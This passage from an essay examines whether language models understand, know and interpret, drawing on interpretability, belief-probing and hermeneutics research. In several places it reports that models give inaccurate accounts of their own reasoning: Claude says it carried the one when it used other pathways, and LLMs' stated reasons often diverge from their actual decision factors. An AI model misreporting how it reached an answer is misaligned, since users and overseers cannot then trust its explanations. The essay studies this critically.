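The examples so far suggest that a model has one method for each task, but this is often false. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways at once. One estimates the size of the answer from stored associations between sums and their results, and arrives at roughly 92. The other considers only the final digits, 6 and 9, and concludes that the answer ends in 5. Neither pathway is enough by itself. Together they give 95, because the next nearest numbers that end in 5 are 85 and 105, which are further from 92. The combination works as long as the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. (Asked how it got 95, Claude instead describes carrying the one.)

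Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony, after the literary critic Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes earlier jurors left on a table and add their own. Some are experts, some judge witnesses by their manner, and nobody is in charge. On the last day, the jury must still give one verdict. The table stands for the state that passes through the network, each day's jurors for the mechanisms in one layer, and the verdict for the next token.

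A model adds 36 and 59 by combining mechanisms of uneven quality, but in other cases one mechanism can replace another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of GPT-2, reports twenty searches for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that could do a task when the researchers blocked all the rest. After each search, they penalised reuse of the connections already found. The searches found several circuits that were each sufficient and overlapped very little, whereas they should have kept finding the same circuit if the task had depended on it. Three connections kept appearing, but when the researchers excluded any one of them, the model still had another way to do the task.

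Models also rely partly on plain memory. Merullo and colleagues measured which of a model's weights matter across many inputs and which matter only in particular cases. Removing the second kind made models worse at reciting texts and at answering factual questions without a source, but left most of their logical reasoning intact. This is only partly reassuring for a doctor, because much of what she wants from a model is specific facts about diseases, which may be stored in the more brittle weights.

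### What one success or failure implies

Because of polyphony, a model's good explanation of a procedure is not reliable evidence that the model can carry it out, and failure at a task is not reliable evidence that the model has no understanding of it.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. But when they asked it to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then answered correctly that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Chacón Sartori tested engineering tasks and found a similar gap between diagnosing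 a problem and solving it.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that there is some understanding behind the model's explanation, since it could both define the rhyme scheme and detect its mistake. That seems right, but anyone who had relied on the definition to predict that the poem would follow the scheme would still have been wrong. A perfect explanation of preeclampsia is therefore weak evidence that the model will recognise it in the doctor's patient. One poem by GPT-4o also doesn't show how later models behave. Many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to check the rhyme.

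Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because a model can contain a sound method that doesn't determine its answer. Llama-3.1-8B often gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". Feucht and colleagues took its internal state from month questions it had answered wrongly and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of cases, the model then output the correct total, which is 30 in this example because October is month 10. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, here June. The random-walk taxi network had an accurate map but applied it to the wrong place. A study of syllogisms found a circuit that correctly judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but mechanisms that responded to the content often outweighed it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument with the premise "All vegetations are institutions"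 than one about apples and fruit. A method may also remain inactive, or the model may be unable to complete it in a single pass through its layers.

Good performance doesn't guarantee a sound method either. In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did well partly by relying on actors' names, some of which appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. Replacing a name often reversed the classification.

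Finding a mechanism doesn't settle whether a model understands. If researchers identify a circuit that uses a sound method and later see the model answer without it, they can't conclude that the model used a worse method, because another sound circuit may have taken over. They also can't dismiss an answer because a rough shortcut contributed to it. The rough estimate of 92 is a useful part of a method that works, whereas a pupil who adds whenever she sees the word "more" probably doesn't understand the problem.

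Behavioural evidence also goes out of date quickly. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which relies on a rule the model learned in training, from fluid understanding, which requires finding a new rule while answering. They cite the ARC-AGI tests, in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and report that people find these puzzles intuitive while language models usually struggle. Yet OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 75.7% on the original puzzles in December 2024, and 87.5% when it could use far more computing power.

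Anyone who claims that language models can't find new rules has to explain these scores. But we can't tell from the scores alone which mechanisms produced them. The gap between the two scores also shows how much performance can depend on the resources a model has while it answers.

### How far the methods reach

Researchers did most of this work on small or old models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the Othello and taxi networks were trained only on moves and turns. Queloz and Beckmann take the findings as proof that networks can form such structures, and infer that larger ones should be able to as well. They also cite research finding that larger models tend to generalise better, even though these models have more capacity to memorise. That makes it plausible that a 2026 model has a good internal picture of preeclampsia, but researchers would have to examine that model on that task to show that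 it does.

The pictures of what happens inside a model are also approximate. The graph for the preeclampsia prompt describes the researchers' substitute network, which doesn't reproduce the original perfectly. Whatever the substitute misses goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Suppressing a feature in the real model is a good check on the graph, but forcing a feature to ten times its maximum creates a state that would never arise in ordinary use.

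Researchers choose the labels, too. The "preeclampsia feature" is a group of features that they combined because these seemed to play the same role. For 36 + 59, Queloz and Beckmann now describe two pathways, while their earlier paper lists three mechanisms, one of which gives the last two digits, 95. The sum of two two-digit numbers is below 200, so the model could find it from the last two digits and a very rough estimate, without working out the last digit separately. Both descriptions could be reasonable summaries of the same network. Labels can also be entirely misleading. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Even a convincing label therefore needs support from experiments in which researchers predict the effect of changing the feature and then check it.

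These limits are awkward for Queloz and Beckmann's own definition of understanding, which requires that sound circuitry control the answer. If a model's successes and failures don't show whether it has that circuitry, the definition gives little guidance about models whose internals nobody has examined. For these models they suggest tests that the doctor could partly run herself, such as trying new and difficult cases, asking the what-if questions about age and pregnancy, and comparing the model's explanations with its performance.

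Such tests can expose a shortcut, but passing a few doesn't rule one out. The doctor can't inspect the model's internal workings to check. Queloz and Beckmann point out that AI companies increasingly publish evidence about internal mechanisms in their reports on new models, and hope that such reports will one day certify that models use sound circuitry for particular tasks. Unless outsiders could repeat the experiments, the doctor would have to trust the company that sells the model.

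## Whether a model can know a fact

A doctor's AI model might know that a patient has preeclampsia without understanding the disease, just as a receptionist can after reading the confirmed diagnosis in the file. On the traditional analysis of knowledge, the model would need a belief that is true, justified and not right merely by luck.

### Truth and belief

Truth is the easiest of these conditions to meet. If a model's words refer to things, as externalists argue, the sentence "Preeclampsia can damage the liver" is true whoever or whatever produces it. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, deny that LLMs have knowledge in the traditional sense, partly because these systems can't evaluate whether a statement is true. But the truth condition, as they state it, requires only that the statement be true. People know many things they couldn't check themselves, such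 as the distance to the Sun.

Their more serious objection concerns belief, which they define as a mental state in which one takes something to be true. They hold that only people and some animals have such states. On this view, saying that a model knows a fact is a category mistake, like saying that the number seven is heavy. But they assume that machines have no mental states, which is most of what is in dispute.

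One reason for assuming that a model can't know a fact is that machines presumably have no conscious experience. *Can AI Know?* (2024) replies that the traditional analysis of knowledge doesn't require experience. A philosophical zombie, a being that behaves as we do but feels nothing, could therefore know things, and so could an AI system. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to change the analysis.

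A sceptic could answer that the analysis already requires experience indirectly, because a zombie couldn't believe anything. But most of a person's beliefs involve no experience at a given moment. The doctor believes that Paris is in France even while she is asleep or thinking about liver enzymes. The sceptic might then say that a belief must at least be able to become conscious. That position is coherent, but it is a substantial claim about belief and needs its own argument.

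### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. This doesn't work with an LLM, which can't spend the dollar and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that helps determine the output. Researchers can search for such a state with probes like those used to recover the Othello board. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling it a belief, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

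The first is accuracy. On questions where the model has had ample chance to learn the answer, most of the beliefs the probe reads should be true, since the point of attributing beliefs is to help explain why the model does well. But accuracy isn't enough. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had apparently detected something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

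A coherence test would have exposed this problem. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the belief. Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to 100%. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked some other property, such as what most Westerners believe, could be almost as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

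Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way for every subject, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about diseases. This would especially help the doctor, who wants to know what the model believes about cases where nobody has the answer yet. Weak evidence suggests that models fail this condition. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction representing truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is for our convenience. A model that represented truth differently for each subject might still track it, though its beliefs would be harder for us to read.

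The use condition requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. If a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, that would be good evidence that the state was guiding its advice. In general, though, use is difficult to test, because how a belief affects behaviour depends on the believer's aims. An honest adviser and a dishonest one could share the belief about umbrellas and recommend opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any LLM meets all four conditions.

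On a superficialist view, a system believes something if its words and actions follow the right stable pattern, whatever is going on inside it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied this idea to simple choices. In one set of problems, LLMs chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. Freedman and Toni fitted a statistical model to each LLM's choices, which gave every attribute a weight. Suppose efficacy gets a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. A drug that is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 against its rival. The statistical model therefore predicts that the LLM will choose the rival, with safety as the deciding attribute.

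These predictions matched the LLMs' new choices about 80% of the time across problems about drugs, policies and software. Freedman and Toni think this is regular enough to count as a weak, "superficial" kind of belief. However, giving safety a heavy weight looks more like preferring safe drugs than believing that a particular drug is safe, and knowing that the drug is safe requires that belief.

### What would justify a model's answer

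Freedman and Toni also asked the LLMs which attribute had mattered most to each choice. Their answers matched the attribute that the statistical model identified as decisive only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the statistical model, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. But the result fits Claude's claim to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, when it had used a different method. If a justified belief is one based on good reasons, a model's ability to state good reasons doesn't show that its belief is justified, because it may not have used those reasons.

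Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, propose a weaker requirement. They count a model's belief as justified if the belief, or the way the model arrived at it, is partly interpretable, so that someone can supply a rationale such as a document in the training data, a series of reasoning steps or a citation. They also mention the confidence of a well-calibrated model, one that is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

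Some of these rationales seem to justify the researcher's belief rather than the model's. Suppose a historian discovers that a village legend about a flood came from a reliable eyewitness. The historian now has a good reason to believe the legend, but the villagers, who have never heard of the eyewitness, have no better reason than before, even though their belief always had a good source. Similarly, a researcher may trace a model's answer about preeclampsia to a good textbook even though nothing in the model records where the answer came from.

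Reliabilists hold that a belief can count as knowledge if a dependable process produced it, even if the believer can't give any reasons. Krzanowski and Lipińska acknowledge that this makes room for knowledge in animals and machines. But one still has to say what the process is and where it is dependable. A model's way of diagnosing preeclampsia could be very reliable for typical patients and poor for unusual ones, so its diagnoses might count as knowledge only for typical patients.

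### Right by luck

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Fierro and colleagues give a well-known example. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a sheep is hidden from his view elsewhere in the field. John's belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field.

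The same thing could happen to a model. Suppose the doctor's model can search the hospital's records, and she asks it whether there is protein in her patient's urine, another sign of preeclampsia. That morning, a software fault switched the patient's results with another woman's. The model retrieves the other woman's report, which is positive, and answers yes. The doctor's patient also has protein in her urine, so the answer is true. It comes from records that are almost always correct, but it is right only because both women had the same result. If the receptionist had read the same report, she wouldn't have known either, so the model's failure to know isn't due to its being a machine.

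Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, mathematical problems together with faulty working that ended in the correct answer. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 8% without any working to 84%, and its stated confidence rose from 74% to 99%, almost as high as with correct working. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24% to 54%, but its confidence fell from 92% to 83%. Kim and colleagues conclude that language models don't handle such evidence well, which seems fairer to GPT-3.5-turbo than to GPT-4o.

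These weren't quite Gettier cases, because the model could have found the mistakes in the prompt, whereas nothing in the other woman's report would have revealed the mix-up. The experiment is better evidence about justification, since it shows how far a model's confidence depends on the quality of the reasons it receives.

### Facts that change after training

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed conditions for knowledge that handle cases of luck without mentioning justification. He argued that someone who knows a fact has a belief that tracks it. She wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. The model with the wrong report fails the first test, because it would still have retrieved the other woman's result and answered yes if the doctor's patient had had no protein in her urine.

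Suppose a model's training text ends in June, when a hospital prefers the drug labetalol for lowering blood pressure in pregnancy. In September, the hospital switches to nifedipine. The model can't look anything up, so it still outputs "labetalol". It doesn't know which drug the hospital prefers, because its answer is false.

Nozick's test makes a difference if the hospital doesn't switch. Suppose its committee considers nifedipine in September and votes six to five to keep labetalol. The model's answer is still true and came from a good source. But if one of the six had voted the other way, the model would have given the same answer and been wrong. On Nozick's account, then, it no longer knows which drug the hospital prefers, although neither the model nor the policy has changed since June.

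A model is more likely to pass this test on most facts about preeclampsia. If the disease didn't affect the liver, doctors would presumably have noticed and written something else, and training would have produced different weights. A model that can search the hospital's current guidelines could also track the hospital's choice of drug, if it searches them instead of answering from its weights.

The test may be too strict. A nurse who reads the policy on Monday wouldn't know if a vote on Tuesday morning changed it. Yet if the policy hasn't changed, many people would say she still knows it on Tuesday afternoon. The same judgment should apply to the model, except that its information may be months old. In practice, the doctor needs to know how quickly the kind of fact she is asking about tends to change, and when the model's training text ends.

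### Five definitions and a platypus

Because philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions into tests for a language model. They illustrated some of the tests by asking Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Whether it knows that platypuses are mammals may depend on which definition is used.

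| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | Doesn't know |
| Justified true belief | It is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for the belief | Knows |
| Knowledge as basic | The model's "knowledge bank" includes it | Not applied |
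| Intellectual virtue | It is true, and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth | Not applied |
| Successful prediction | The model probably has true beliefs about it and about whatever relevant matters follow from it | Knows |

Fierro and colleagues interpret the model's answers to mean that it believes platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. It fails the first test because these beliefs imply that platypuses aren't mammals. It passes the second because, when they asked it to explain step by step, it listed platypuses' mammalian features and correctly described platypuses as an exception. It passes the last because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals, so the conflict rarely leads to mistakes.

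The first verdict is doubtful. People say that dogs have four legs without denying that some dogs have three, and "mammals do not lay eggs" is naturally read as the same kind of generalisation. The model's longer explanation even included the statement that some mammals lay eggs. Its short answer was loosely worded, but it doesn't show that the model believed a contradiction. The definition is also too demanding for people, because it requires anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe everything that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.

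The second verdict is premature, since a correct explanation may not be how the model reached its answer. The model could have stored "the platypus is a mammal" as a single association and produced the explanation only when someone asked for it. Fierro and colleagues warn that researchers must verify the steps, but checking that each step is true doesn't show that the model relied on it.

Fierro and colleagues also misattribute two of the definitions, or at least describe the philosophers' views misleadingly. They credit Nozick with defining knowledge as justified true belief, although he replaced justification with tracking. They also write that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition in 1963, eighteen years before Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* appeared. They describe Timothy Williamson as a relativist for whom the truth of a statement depends on the agent. Williamson does think that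 knowledge is basic and can't be broken down into belief and further conditions, but in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) he holds that one can know a statement only if it is true. The "knowledge bank" test doesn't require truth, so a model could pass it with a falsehood.

In 2024 Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They asked whether LLMs have knowledge now and whether they could have it in theory.

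| | Yes, now | No, now | Yes, in theory | No, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 24% | 33% |
| Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided, thought the question unclear or gave some other answer. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists responded. The results show what some interested people thought in 2024, but experts' opinions aren't a test of what a model knows.

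The two groups disagreed less about the definitions. Most people in both groups agreed with the virtue definition (62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists). It is also one of the hardest to apply to an LLM, because there is no settled way to tell whether a model is aiming at the truth. The definition the survey took from Williamson was rejected by 84% of philosophers, but they may not have been disagreeing with him, given how Fierro and colleagues describe his view.

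### Tacit and instrumental knowledge

Some philosophers think models have a kind of knowledge that the traditional analysis doesn't describe. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that LLMs can have tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge is weaker than explicit knowledge, which a system has if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". But it requires more than conforming to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might conform both to the rule that cats have pointed ears and to the rule that they have slit pupils. It tacitly knows one of these rules only if it has an internal structure that corresponds to that rule and helps cause its answers.

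Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding thinks that LLMs can, and cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found where a model represented the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They edited that representation so that the model placed the tower in Berlin. Its answers to other questions changed to match, for instance by putting the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised separate sentences about the tower.

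Budding acknowledges that some philosophers wouldn't call this knowledge, because a system might have tacit knowledge of a rule without the concepts needed to state it. The experiment raises another difficulty. After the edit, the model has an internal structure that represents the tower as being in Berlin and controls its answers in the same way as before. If that is all tacit knowledge takes, the model now tacitly knows something false. Budding's account seems closer to a description of tacit belief, which would count as knowledge only if it were also true and had some connection with the facts.

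In 2024 the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that LLMs have "instrumental knowledge". Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, report that Yildirim and Paul analyse this as success at generating the next token in particular kinds of task. Yildirim and Paul suggest that this success may come from inferring a task's structure, which may reflect causes in the real world. If so, LLMs might build up the kind of worldly knowledge that people have.

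Goddu and colleagues reply that a model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and that only the people who make and use a tool have knowledge. This is plausible for a map, since whoever drew it knew the streets. But if the doctor's model correctly diagnoses a patient who has puzzled everyone, neither the doctor nor the company that built the model knew the diagnosis beforehand. That doesn't show that the model knew it, because perhaps nobody did until the doctor confirmed it.

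Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction can't lead to an understanding of causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light appear on a wall in the same order can predict the next colour without knowing that it comes from a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. They say people learn about causes by acting and seeing what their actions change, which a system that only predicts can't do. They are right that predicting a sequence doesn't require knowing its cause. But an LLM's training text includes many reports of what happened when people did something, such as giving a drug to half the patients in a trial. Post-training also rewards the model for outputs that work, such as code that passes its tests. So their argument doesn't show that such training could never produce causal knowledge.

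The proposal also has a problem that doesn't depend on these arguments. If instrumental knowledge is only success at predicting text, the sceptic has no reason to deny that LLMs have it. Goddu and colleagues call LLMs impressive but dispute whether such success is knowledge. If instrumental knowledge also includes a grasp of what makes the answers true, the sceptic does deny that LLMs have it, and success at prediction doesn't prove her wrong. That would take evidence that the model represents the relevant part of the world and uses that representation.

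### Telling belief from fact

A model may also need to distinguish what people believe from what is true. If a patient tells the doctor's model that she believes her headaches come from her new glasses, the model should be able to record her belief even if she is wrong. In 2025 Suzgun and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests this ability among others. One of its tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but LLMs answered no more often when X was false than when it was true.

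Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the task with ten open-weight models and eighteen expressions, such as "I think" and "I was told". With "I believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate when X was true. When a speaker said she doubted something true, the models often answered that she didn't doubt it.

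These results make sense if the models were checking the facts instead of answering the question. Nguyen and Salim had another LLM classify a sample of the models' written reasoning, and in 43% of it the models mainly checked whether X was true. On false statements, they were right 25% of the time when they reasoned this way and 76% of the time otherwise. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models could therefore do the task much better than their first results suggested, but tended to check facts instead. The study didn't include the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

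The mistake is understandable, because people rarely state a belief and then ask someone else what they believe. Someone who did might well want to know whether she was right. But the mistake would matter to a doctor who was using a model to take notes and wanted a record of what the patient thought.

Results like these show how a model handles words such as "believe" and "know", not whether it knows anything. Children, for example, know where their toys are before they can use the word "know". A program that answered yes to every question of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" would get a perfect score without having any information about the world. A model may wrongly answer no because it has the correct information that X is false.

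## What interpreting is, and whether machines do it

Suppose a patient who has tablets for high blood pressure writes on her admission form, "I'm not taking the tablets because of the headaches." She may mean that she has stopped taking them because they give her headaches, or that she does take them, but for some other reason than headaches. A blood pressure of 162/98 would be her untreated level if she has stopped, but would mean the treatment isn't working well enough if she hasn't. Her doctor uses a model to summarise such forms, and it writes "Stopped blood-pressure tablets (headaches)". Whether the model interpreted her sentence depends on what interpreting is.

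### Interpreting, classifying and decoding

To interpret something that has more than one possible reading is to decide, for reasons one can defend, what it means. A patient might say something that could mean she has stopped taking her tablets. Tossing a coin would settle whether to treat her as having stopped, but nobody would call that interpreting her sentence. A doctor who concludes that she has stopped might point out that she last collected a month's supply ten weeks ago. A colleague could reply that she may use a second pharmacy, and the doctor might reconsider.

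Decoding needs no such reasons. A telegraph operator who turns Morse code into letters uses a key that gives one letter for each pattern of dots and dashes, so the operator never has to choose between readings. Classifying, or sorting things into categories, takes no interpretation if the criteria are fixed, as when a laboratory machine flags every urine sample with more than a certain amount of protein. Whoever chose the threshold may have had to interpret evidence, however. A program can also translate by rule, for example by always replacing the German word "Schloss" with "castle". This will work well in a guide to Bavaria but badly in an advertisement for bicycles, because "Schloss" also means "lock".

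The programmer could add a rule that "Schloss" means a lock whenever the word for "bicycle" appears nearby, and then add hundreds of similar rules, so the boundary between following rules and interpreting is not sharp. But an interpreter can also consider things nobody listed in advance, such as the date on a prescription.

### What readers bring to a text

The philosophical study of interpretation is called hermeneutics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, philosophers in this tradition describe understanding as success in interpreting. In the early nineteenth century, Friedrich Schleiermacher distinguished the grammatical side of any discourse, which is what the language contributes to the meaning, from the psychological side, which is what the author's mind contributes. English grammar allows both readings of the patient's sentence, so the doctor has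 to consider what this woman probably had in mind.

According to Inwood's *Hermeneutics* (1998), we cannot understand the whole of a text unless we understand its parts, or the parts unless we understand the whole. This is called the hermeneutic circle. Suppose the doctor sees "nifedipine, twice a day" at the top of the form. She assumes that the patient is on treatment, so she takes the sentence about headaches to mean that the tablets are for something else. Then she notices the date of the last prescription. The form as a whole now looks like that of a patient who has stopped her treatment, and the sentence about headaches looks like her reason for stopping. The first line now seems to record what someone prescribed, not what the patient takes.

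Hans-Georg Gadamer emphasised the expectations readers have before they begin. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) explains that he restored a positive sense to the word "prejudice", using it for judgments that history has formed in us and that make understanding possible. The doctor expects people to stop taking tablets that make them feel ill, because her teachers and colleagues have often seen it happen. Without an expectation of this kind, she would have no reason to connect the headaches with the prescription date. Gadamer called a person's whole outlook their horizon, and described understanding as a fusion of the reader's horizon with that of the text.

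Inwood asks whether the presuppositions we inevitably bring make every interpretation arbitrary, or at least endlessly revisable. The doctor's case suggests that interpretations are endlessly revisable but not arbitrary. Her first reading fitted her expectations, but the date counted against it. Another fact could still count against her second reading.

Martin Heidegger, who taught Gadamer, argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that interpretation is part of what it is to be human, not just a technique for reading texts. On his account, we find ourselves in situations we didn't choose, and our moods and existing concerns determine which possibilities seem relevant to us. When we interpret something, we make explicit what we already grasp through our involvement in the situation. The doctor, for example, treats the form as something to act on before she considers what any sentence in it means.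 Some of Heidegger's followers conclude that only a being with something at stake can interpret.

### X-rays, faces and prompts

The American philosopher Don Ihde extended hermeneutics from texts to instruments. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, give his example of a radiologist who "reads" an X-ray film that has no words on it. Ihde called this kind of reading "material hermeneutics". The machine affects what the radiologist can see, but she does the interpreting.

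In 2020 Soraj Hongladarom argued that facial recognition software interprets a face before a person sees the result. An airport guard sees a name that the software has already chosen by comparing a traveller's face with stored ones, and then has to decide what to make of it. Hongladarom called the software's part machine hermeneutics. He and van der Vaeren extend the idea to ChatGPT, which has to interpret a prompt to answer it. They contrast it with a thermometer, where the mercury expands and a person reads off the temperature, but nothing in the thermometer relates the change to anything else. ChatGPT relates the prompt to what it has learned, and its answer adds something that wasn't in the prompt.

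Hongladarom and van der Vaeren accept that ChatGPT doesn't understand text entirely as people do, but they don't think its lack of bodily experience rules out interpretation. They point out that researchers make sense of distant events by reading about them at a desk, and that bats make sense of dark caves in a way people can't share. They also dismiss ChatGPT's statement that it can't interpret the world, because people trained it to describe itself that way.

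They infer too quickly that a system interprets because it produces a meaningful result. Suppose a blurred photograph shows one of two sisters, and the software outputs the elder's name because her similarity score is 0.81 and the younger's is 0.79. It has settled an open question, as a radiologist does when she decides that a shadow on a lung is a scar and not a tumour. But the radiologist can explain what about the shadow's edge persuaded her, and she would look again if she learned that last year's X-ray showed no shadow. Software that only compares faces would output the same name even if the elder sister had been abroad when the photograph was taken. It is closer to the laboratory machine than Hongladarom allows. A language model is a better candidate for interpreting, because its answer may change if the user mentions the trip.

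*The Janusian face of facial recognition, part 1* rejects machine hermeneutics altogether because, it argues, genuine signs involve a relation among three things. In the usual account, these are the sign, what it stands for, and the meaning it has for an interpreter. The paper holds that the machine has only two-way relations, so the human animal does the sign-reading. This is plausible for a program that links faces to names. Extending the argument to language models would require showing that nothing inside a model could play the third role, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

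Demichelis (2024), in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, also thinks that machines interpret. People used to instruct computers in code, which was meant to exclude ambiguity, but they now type requests in ordinary language, which the machine has to interpret. People must also interpret the machine. Even experts have to do this, because techniques for explaining a neural network's decision only estimate how much each input mattered. Yet Demichelis concludes that these systems understand nothing, and proposes calling what they do "artificial interpretation". He argues that understanding involves a feeling, the one that makes people exclaim "Got it!" Pupils who recite a lesson well without understanding it lack this feeling, and so do computers, because they can't feel anything.

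The position that machines interpret but never understand is hard to maintain. If understanding is successful interpretation, such a machine would never interpret successfully. But if a model takes the patient's sentence in the right way because of the prescription date, it has succeeded at something. Hempel and de Regt also pointed out that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether one understands. Anyone who denies that machines interpret needs better grounds.

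### Having something at stake

John Haugeland argued that computers can't understand ordinary language because they "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that, in his view, computers have no sense of self and so can't feel diminished or enlarged by what happens. Some stories make sense only to someone who has felt guilt, shame or embarrassment. Haugeland gives the example of a story about an embarrassing event, and says that a person translating it into German would have to understand why the event was embarrassing.

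A translator who doesn't care about the patients is a hard case for this view. Suppose the hospital pays her by the word to translate admission forms into German. German normally uses a different word order for each meaning of the sentence about the tablets, so she has to choose. She checks the prescription date and decides that the patient has stopped. She has interpreted the sentence, although her only stake in it is her fee.

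Haugeland's defenders can reply that she is still someone who cares about things. She has had headaches, and knows how tempting it is to stop taking something that seems to cause them. Lemelin (2025) defends a version of this reply in *Haugeland's understanding*. He argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and he opposes "additive" theories, which roughly treat understanding language as one ability and caring as a separate one that a creature might also have. On his "transformative" alternative, caring changes what understanding is throughout.

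The reply explains why the translator doesn't refute Haugeland, but it also makes his claim harder to test. If caring were a source of information about what people are likely to mean, a system without it should choose the wrong reading more often, which could be tested. A model might get some of that information from what many people have written about giving up their tablets. If caring is instead part of what interpreting is, no number of correct readings by a model would count against Haugeland. The claim then needs support from Heidegger's account of human existence, so someone who doesn't accept that account has little reason to accept the claim.

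### Belonging to a tradition

Another ground for denying that machines interpret is that a model has no tradition of its own. Razeghi reports that Pinell, who draws on Gadamer, thinks LLMs lack four things that human language users have: a footing in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. (Including understanding in this list assumes part of what is in dispute.) On this view, an LLM can produce fluent text but doesn't take part in the conversation through which a community passes on its picture of the world.

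*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) grants that models have something closer to a tradition, calling their training data a "distorted analogue" of the history that shapes a human reader. A model's predictions come from the statistical regularities of its corpus, which contains far more text from some languages and groups than from others. The doctor's model may well predict that people will stop taking tablets that give them headaches, because so many patients have written about doing so. Its predictions may be worse for patients whose communities have written less, or who describe their symptoms in terms that rarely appear in English.

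A person can interpret texts from a tradition she learned through reading. Nobody alive belongs to Homer's community, and a scholar who interprets the *Iliad* knows that community mostly from what it left behind. She does belong to a community of scholars, who will tell her when her reading is far-fetched. More importantly for Gadamer, the encounter with the text can change her expectations. A model with frozen weights can revise its reading within one conversation, for instance when the doctor mentions the prescription date, but it will bring the same expectations to the next patient's form unless its developers retrain it or it stores what it learned. That differs from the doctor, who will remember the mistake. But a person with severe amnesia could still interpret the form in front of her, even if she might forget the mistake by the next morning.

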